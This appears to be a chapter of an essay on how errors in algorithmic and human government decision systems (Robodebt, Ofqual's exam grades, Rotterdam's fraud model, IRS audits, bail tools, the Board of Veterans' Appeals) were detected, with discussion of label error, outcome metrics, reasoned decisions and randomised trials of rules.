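Most of the errors in the eight cases were found using information that the system had not produced, as judges' mistakes were when researchers compared one judge's cases with another's. A few were found without such information.

| Case | Figure reported | Where the error lay | What exposed it | Outside information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit as code | Tickets issued | Turning the rule into code | 52 programmers coding it separately | No |
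| AI Economist | Welfare score in the simulation | Metric: simulated workers stood in for people | Games with paid players | Yes |
| Drafting and cutting regulations | Minutes per draft, requirements removed | Metric: it left out what the rules do | Staff who read a draft, and courts that read the reasons for grant decisions | Partly: statutes and cited studies, but no data on effects |
| Exam grades | National spread of grades | Rule: it tied pupils to their school's past results | Comparison with teachers' grades | Yes, though those grades were too generous |
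| Tax audits | Share of audits that found an error | Objective | Rerunning the selection on randomly examined returns | Yes |
| Robodebt | Savings | Rule: it averaged a year's income | Lawyers and a tribunal member reading the statute | No |
| Rotterdam and Amsterdam | Problems found, compared with older methods | Training data and labels | Changing one trait (Rotterdam), rechecking flagged applications (Amsterdam) | Rotterdam no, Amsterdam yes |
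| Pretrial release | Missed court dates and arrests among people released | Metric: it had no outcomes for people in jail | Comparing lenient and strict judges, and a randomised trial | Yes |

Several cases had more than one fault, and the table gives the best documented. The IRS, for instance, also counted unanswered letters as errors, which is a fault in its records rather than its objective. Somebody found an error in all eight cases, so they can't show how often errors go unnoticed.

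The reported figures were mostly true. Virginia did cut its requirements, and England's grades in August 2020 were close to those of earlier years. Checking the arithmetic behind these figures would have found no errors.

### Errors that needed no outside data

Robodebt is the clearest exception. The government lawyers and the tribunal member who rejected averaging did not know how many debts were false, but they could see that the method conflicted with the law. At West Point, the results from 52 programs varied enough to show that a speed limit has no single meaning in code. The Rotterdam reporters only had to change the gender in people's records and run the model again.

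In these cases somebody checked the system against an existing commitment, such as a statute or the principle that gender alone should not make a person a suspect. One clear breach is enough to show an error, whatever its consequences.

But none of these checks could measure the damage, such as how many Robodebt debts were false or whether Rotterdam wrongly flagged women more often than men. Reading a rule can show that it contains an error, but measuring the damage also requires facts about the people affected, from pay records, a recheck or some other source.

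Ofqual's model could have been another exception. Running a class like Amina's through the formula before grades were issued would have shown that an outstanding pupil at an average school would probably miss the top grade. The AI Economist's workers also found a loophole in their own tax schedule without outside help. Simple internal checks can therefore find more errors than the last column of the table suggests. They only help if somebody acts on the findings, which officials failed to do with the lawyers' advice on Robodebt.

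### What can go wrong with a label

When a program learns from past records, the fault is often in the label, the recorded outcome that it learns to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of error in labels.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters | Rotterdam could label a forgotten flatmate as fraud |
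| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A text message gets Lee to court |
| Selective labels | The outcome appears only after one of the possible decisions | Nobody sees whether a jailed defendant would have returned |
| Selection bias | Past decisions left some groups over- or under-represented | Rotterdam's training data had 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880 |
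| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | A judge notices relatives in the courtroom |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise only when the decision can influence the outcome, which is one reason bail decisions are much harder to check than a number-plate camera's readings. The camera doesn't change the plate, so a person can check the reading against the plate.

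Tax audits don't fit this division neatly. An audit doesn't change how much tax a person failed to report that year, but it determines whether anybody finds out. The IRS therefore doesn't know how much tax went unreported on most returns, just as a court doesn't know what jailed defendants would have done if released. The IRS's problem is milder because it can later audit a return it skipped, while a court can't go back and release a defendant to see what would have happened.

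Guerdan and colleagues' classification excludes programs that generate text and programs that learn by trial and error, so it doesn't cover AI-drafted regulations or the AI Economist. It also doesn't cover Robodebt's averaging, which involved no learning.

Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps that developers tend to treat as one. Somebody first chooses a record to stand for the outcome that matters, and a program then learns to predict that record. Developers can use cases they held back to test the prediction but not the choice of record, because the data don't include the outcome that matters. Rotterdam's evaluation, for example, tested only how well the model predicted the city's own fraud labels.

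Several tests can partly check the choice of record. The easiest is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and co-authors. The tester imagines a program that predicts the record perfectly, then lists the worries that remain. Elzayn and colleagues came close to running this test with real data in their oracle programs. Even perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits left a large racial gap in tax audits, so better prediction alone could not have removed it.

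Developers can also train a program on one record and see whether it predicts related ones, such as rearrests as well as missed court dates. If it does, the first record is more credible, unless all the records share a fault. As Casey and Niblett note, data on crimes committed on bail may reflect the biases and resources of the police and prosecutors. Records of two kinds of arrest could agree only because both depend on where officers patrol.

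One can also work out how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn a conclusion. Suppose investigators check 100 flagged men and 100 flagged women, and record that 30 of the men and 40 of the women did nothing wrong. The gap would vanish if the investigators had mistakenly cleared ten of those women. Somebody who knows how the investigators work can judge whether ten such mistakes are plausible, even without knowing the truth about any one person.

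### A board of human judges

Humans can also produce flattering figures about their own work. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who think the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wrongly refused them benefits. Its roughly 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year. For over a decade the Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

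The figure came from a quality review programme that the Board set up in 1998. Staff lawyers examined a random 5 to 10% of draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The accuracy rate was the share of drafts in which they found no error.

Drafts were selected for review at random, so *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could treat the programme as an experiment. Co-author David Ames, a former chief of the review office, had come to suspect that its work did not help veterans. The study compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the reviews removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court above the Board should have sent fewer of them back. The reviews had no appreciable effect on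 either.

Chance is unlikely to have hidden a real benefit. Even if the reviewers checked only 5% of cases, they would have covered 30,000. If the court sent back, say, 5% of all the Board's decisions, the rate among those 30,000 would have a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so a fall from 5% to 4.5% would have been easy to detect.

Veterans appeal only some decisions and probably choose the worst, so the court can send back many of the appeals even when the Board is highly accurate. For example, if 60 of 1,000 decisions contain errors and veterans appeal 75, including all 60, the court will send back 80% of the appeals even though the Board is 94% accurate. In that case, though, the court would rarely send back a decision that the reviewers had passed as free of errors. When veterans appealed such decisions, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

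The reviewers and the court defined error differently. Curda's testimony for GAO, *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), describes the review in more recent years. Reviewers looked only for errors that were "undebatable", and the chief and most of the team had to agree on each one. In fiscal 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under a new appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against the Board's goal of 92%. Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether anyone corrected the errors. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked it. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

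From fiscal 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. The Board replied that the court rarely reverses its decisions outright. About three-quarters of the reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanation, which the law doesn't define, and in many cases the two sides had reached an agreement in mediation without a judge reviewing the case. The Board's point is fair, because a returned case doesn't prove that the veteran deserved the money. But court officials told GAO that in these agreements VA generally acknowledges a factual or legal error, or a need for more information. The court's figure is also only a proxy for error, although the Board couldn't adjust it.

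Ho and colleagues conclude that the reviews were ineffective "likely by design", since correcting more errors would have meant reporting a lower accuracy rate. A Robodebt official who found false debts was in the same position, because finding them reduced the savings. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the programme gave Congress no meaningful measure of performance. But agencies do sometimes report poor results about themselves. According to GAO, when VA tested a new quality programme in fiscal 1998, it reported that less than 70% of its regional offices' disability decisions were accurate.

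The Board's experience shows that a random sample isn't enough. The Board checked a random sample of cases, but it also decided what counted as a mistake. The court had its own standard, but applied it only to cases that veterans chose to appeal. The Board could have combined the two by asking, say, retired judges of the court to assess a random sample of its decisions. Four hundred decisions a year would be a small addition to the roughly 300 drafts its own reviewers were reading every month.

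Casey and Niblett expect that bias, once detected, is easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. The Board's experience is some evidence that people are hard to correct, since years of memos achieved little. But after Amsterdam corrected its model for one bias, the opposite bias appeared in the pilot.

### What a perfect score would leave out

Suppose the Board rightly refuses a veteran's claim but doesn't explain why. He has lost no money, so a check on payments alone would find no error. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, would say that the Board still owed him something. They assume for the sake of argument that the machines work, so better accuracy wouldn't answer their objection. Applied to outcome metrics, it goes like this:

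1. The state must treat people as able to run certain parts of their own lives, and must itself act through officials who can give reasons.
2. Some decisions therefore matter as acts. A will, a marriage, a vote or a court's judgment is valuable partly because somebody decided it, whatever follows from it.
3. An outcome metric records only what follows.
4. A system can therefore score perfectly and still deprive people of something the law owes them.

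Endicott and Yeung imagine an overloaded tribunal that could pass its simpler cases either to newly qualified solicitors or to a program that predicts the tribunal's decisions with perfect accuracy. The solicitors would sometimes decide differently from the tribunal. Endicott and Yeung still prefer the solicitors, because they would listen to arguments and decide on the basis of reasons, whereas the program would only simulate a judgment.

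They make a similar point about property. If a program infers from a woman's data that she would like to give her uncle a present, and sends him one, he has nothing to thank her for. Uniform rules can also matter in themselves. A program might judge a teenager's maturity better than a fixed voting age does, but by fixing an age the community declines to rank its members' judgment.

The objection doesn't apply to every use of algorithms. Endicott and Yeung see no necessary harm in computer-assessed driving tests, or in traffic lights that adapt to the flow of cars, because nobody needs a reasoned public decision about which lane has the green light. They admit they can't list every decision that does need one.

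One reply is that vague aims hide errors. Casey and Niblett point out that lawmakers who leave a law's purpose vague still make value judgments but can obscure them. A judge who supplies her own aims reduces democratic accountability, and she may introduce a bad aim without disclosing it. Written reasons don't necessarily help, since a judge may write an opinion to justify a decision she reached on other grounds. Lower-court judges also issue many rulings without a written opinion.

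Casey and Niblett could accept the first and third premises, so the dispute is about the second. By their definition, a correct result contains no error even if nobody reasoned their way to it, whereas Endicott and Yeung think something has still gone wrong.

Evidence about real judges can weaken the second premise but can't refute it. If judges' published reasons seldom determine their decisions, people lose less when a program replaces the judge. But Endicott and Yeung concede that human courts can be arbitrary, and argue that a flawed attempt at reasoned government is better than giving up the attempt, which more data on outcomes won't settle.

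A lawmaker could try to satisfy both sides by adding reasons to the metric, for example by counting the share of decisions that come with an adequate explanation. This might help veterans if the person who writes the explanation can also change the decision. If a language model writes the explanation after the decision is made, the share will rise even though nobody has done any more reasoning.

### Whether lawsuits correct the law

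People sometimes defend ordinary law by saying that it corrects itself. On this view, somebody harmed by a bad rule takes the government to court, and the judgment changes the rule.

In 1978, the law professor Jerry Mashaw documented inaccuracy in agency decisions. According to a speaker at a symposium held by ACUS (2020), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, Mashaw concluded that outcomes depended more on who decided a case than on its facts, and that individual appeals were extremely ineffective against systematic error.

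Cases returned by the court made up almost 14% of the Board of Veterans' Appeals' workload in fiscal 2022, yet officials had not analysed why the court kept returning them. An appeal might get one veteran a better decision, but it did nothing for another who had received the same poorly explained refusal and didn't appeal. Disputed claims took an average of seven years to resolve, according to Stanford News. GAO has since recorded that the Board is developing monthly reports to show judges which of their decisions the court sent back. These would at least use individual appeals to provide information about the system.

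Even a clear win in one case may change nothing for anyone else. In Australia the tribunal questioned income averaging in 431 decisions, and the department kept using it. Courts are more effective when the fault is in the rule itself and the ruling binds the agency, as when a judge blocked new restrictions on teenage pregnancy grants. They are less useful against an error that appears only in averages, such as a small bias in everyone's speed limit.

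Algorithmic judging would also reduce the supply of new cases, through which Casey and Niblett concede the law develops. They point out that if one program decided every case, the differences between judges could disappear. They count this inconsistency against human judges, but researchers use it to discover judges' mistakes, and the New York bail study relied on it. Without it, nobody would find out what happens when people like those the program detains go free.

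### Experimenting with rules

Casey and Niblett suggest that such a program may need artificial randomisation. If it recommended jail for 2,500 of 10,000 defendants, and 500 of those were only just above the cut-off, a court could release 100 of the 500 by lot. If 30 of them missed court, the court could estimate the risk near the cut-off at about 30%, give or take nine points, and compare this with the program's forecast. The lottery would never jail anyone the program would have released, but someone it freed might commit a crime.

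A less drastic remedy is an expiry date, after which a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it, so somebody has to make the case for keeping it. But an expiry date doesn't produce evidence. If lawmakers had renewed Robodebt because of its savings, they would have renewed the false debts too. The original law would need to specify what evidence will be collected before the deadline, who will collect it, and from what source. A good rule can also lapse because a legislature is busy or deadlocked.

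Introducing a law in stages produces evidence. For example, a government could bring in new speed limits in ten towns this year and ten others next year, then compare the two groups.

| | Crashes, year before | Crashes, first year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten towns with new limits | 5,000 | 4,300 | −700 |
| Ten towns still waiting | 5,000 | 4,600 | −400 |

In this invented example, the new limits seem to have prevented about 300 crashes. A government that looked only at the first row would claim 700, although 400 of those would probably have been avoided without the limits, perhaps because cars became safer. If crashes are independent, the estimate has a standard error of about 137, so it is a little over two standard errors from zero. Differences between towns would make the real uncertainty larger.

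The government should choose at random which towns go first, making this a randomised trial. If officials start with the towns that had the worst year, crashes there will probably fall anyway, because a bad year is partly bad luck. It makes sense to randomise towns rather than individual drivers because, as Hellgardt argued, giving drivers on the same road different limits might itself cause crashes.

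A trial can show that a rule changed a metric, but not whether the metric measures the right thing. If the new limits only moved crashes to places where nobody reports them, a trial could show convincingly that the limits reduced reported crashes, even though the total number of crashes hadn't fallen.

Many people will also object that the law should treat like cases alike. Two defendants with identical files would get different treatment, and nothing about either of them would explain the difference. Endicott and Yeung call government arbitrary when it doesn't respond to reasons, and a lottery can look like a pure example. Casey and Niblett predict that people will be more squeamish about arbitrary variation when it is intentional and automated than when it comes with a judge's reasoning.

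Part of the answer is that chance already affects people's cases, since a defendant in New York might get a lenient judge or a strict one. A government that draws lots can also explain that it doesn't know which rule is better and wants to find out. That reason holds only while the government is truly unsure, so the trial should stop once it is clear which rule is better. The reason is also much stronger for some decisions than others. Few people would mind a trial of text-message reminders, but drawing lots for prison sentences or the right to vote would seem wrong even if the government learned a great deal from it.

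Staggering makes the unfairness temporary, because everyone eventually comes under the new rule. A lottery that only decides which officials' work gets an extra check is even easier to defend. The Board of Veterans' Appeals ran one for years. Because drafts were selected at random, Ho and colleagues could show that the reviews made no appreciable difference, so veterans whose draft decisions were not reviewed lost very little.
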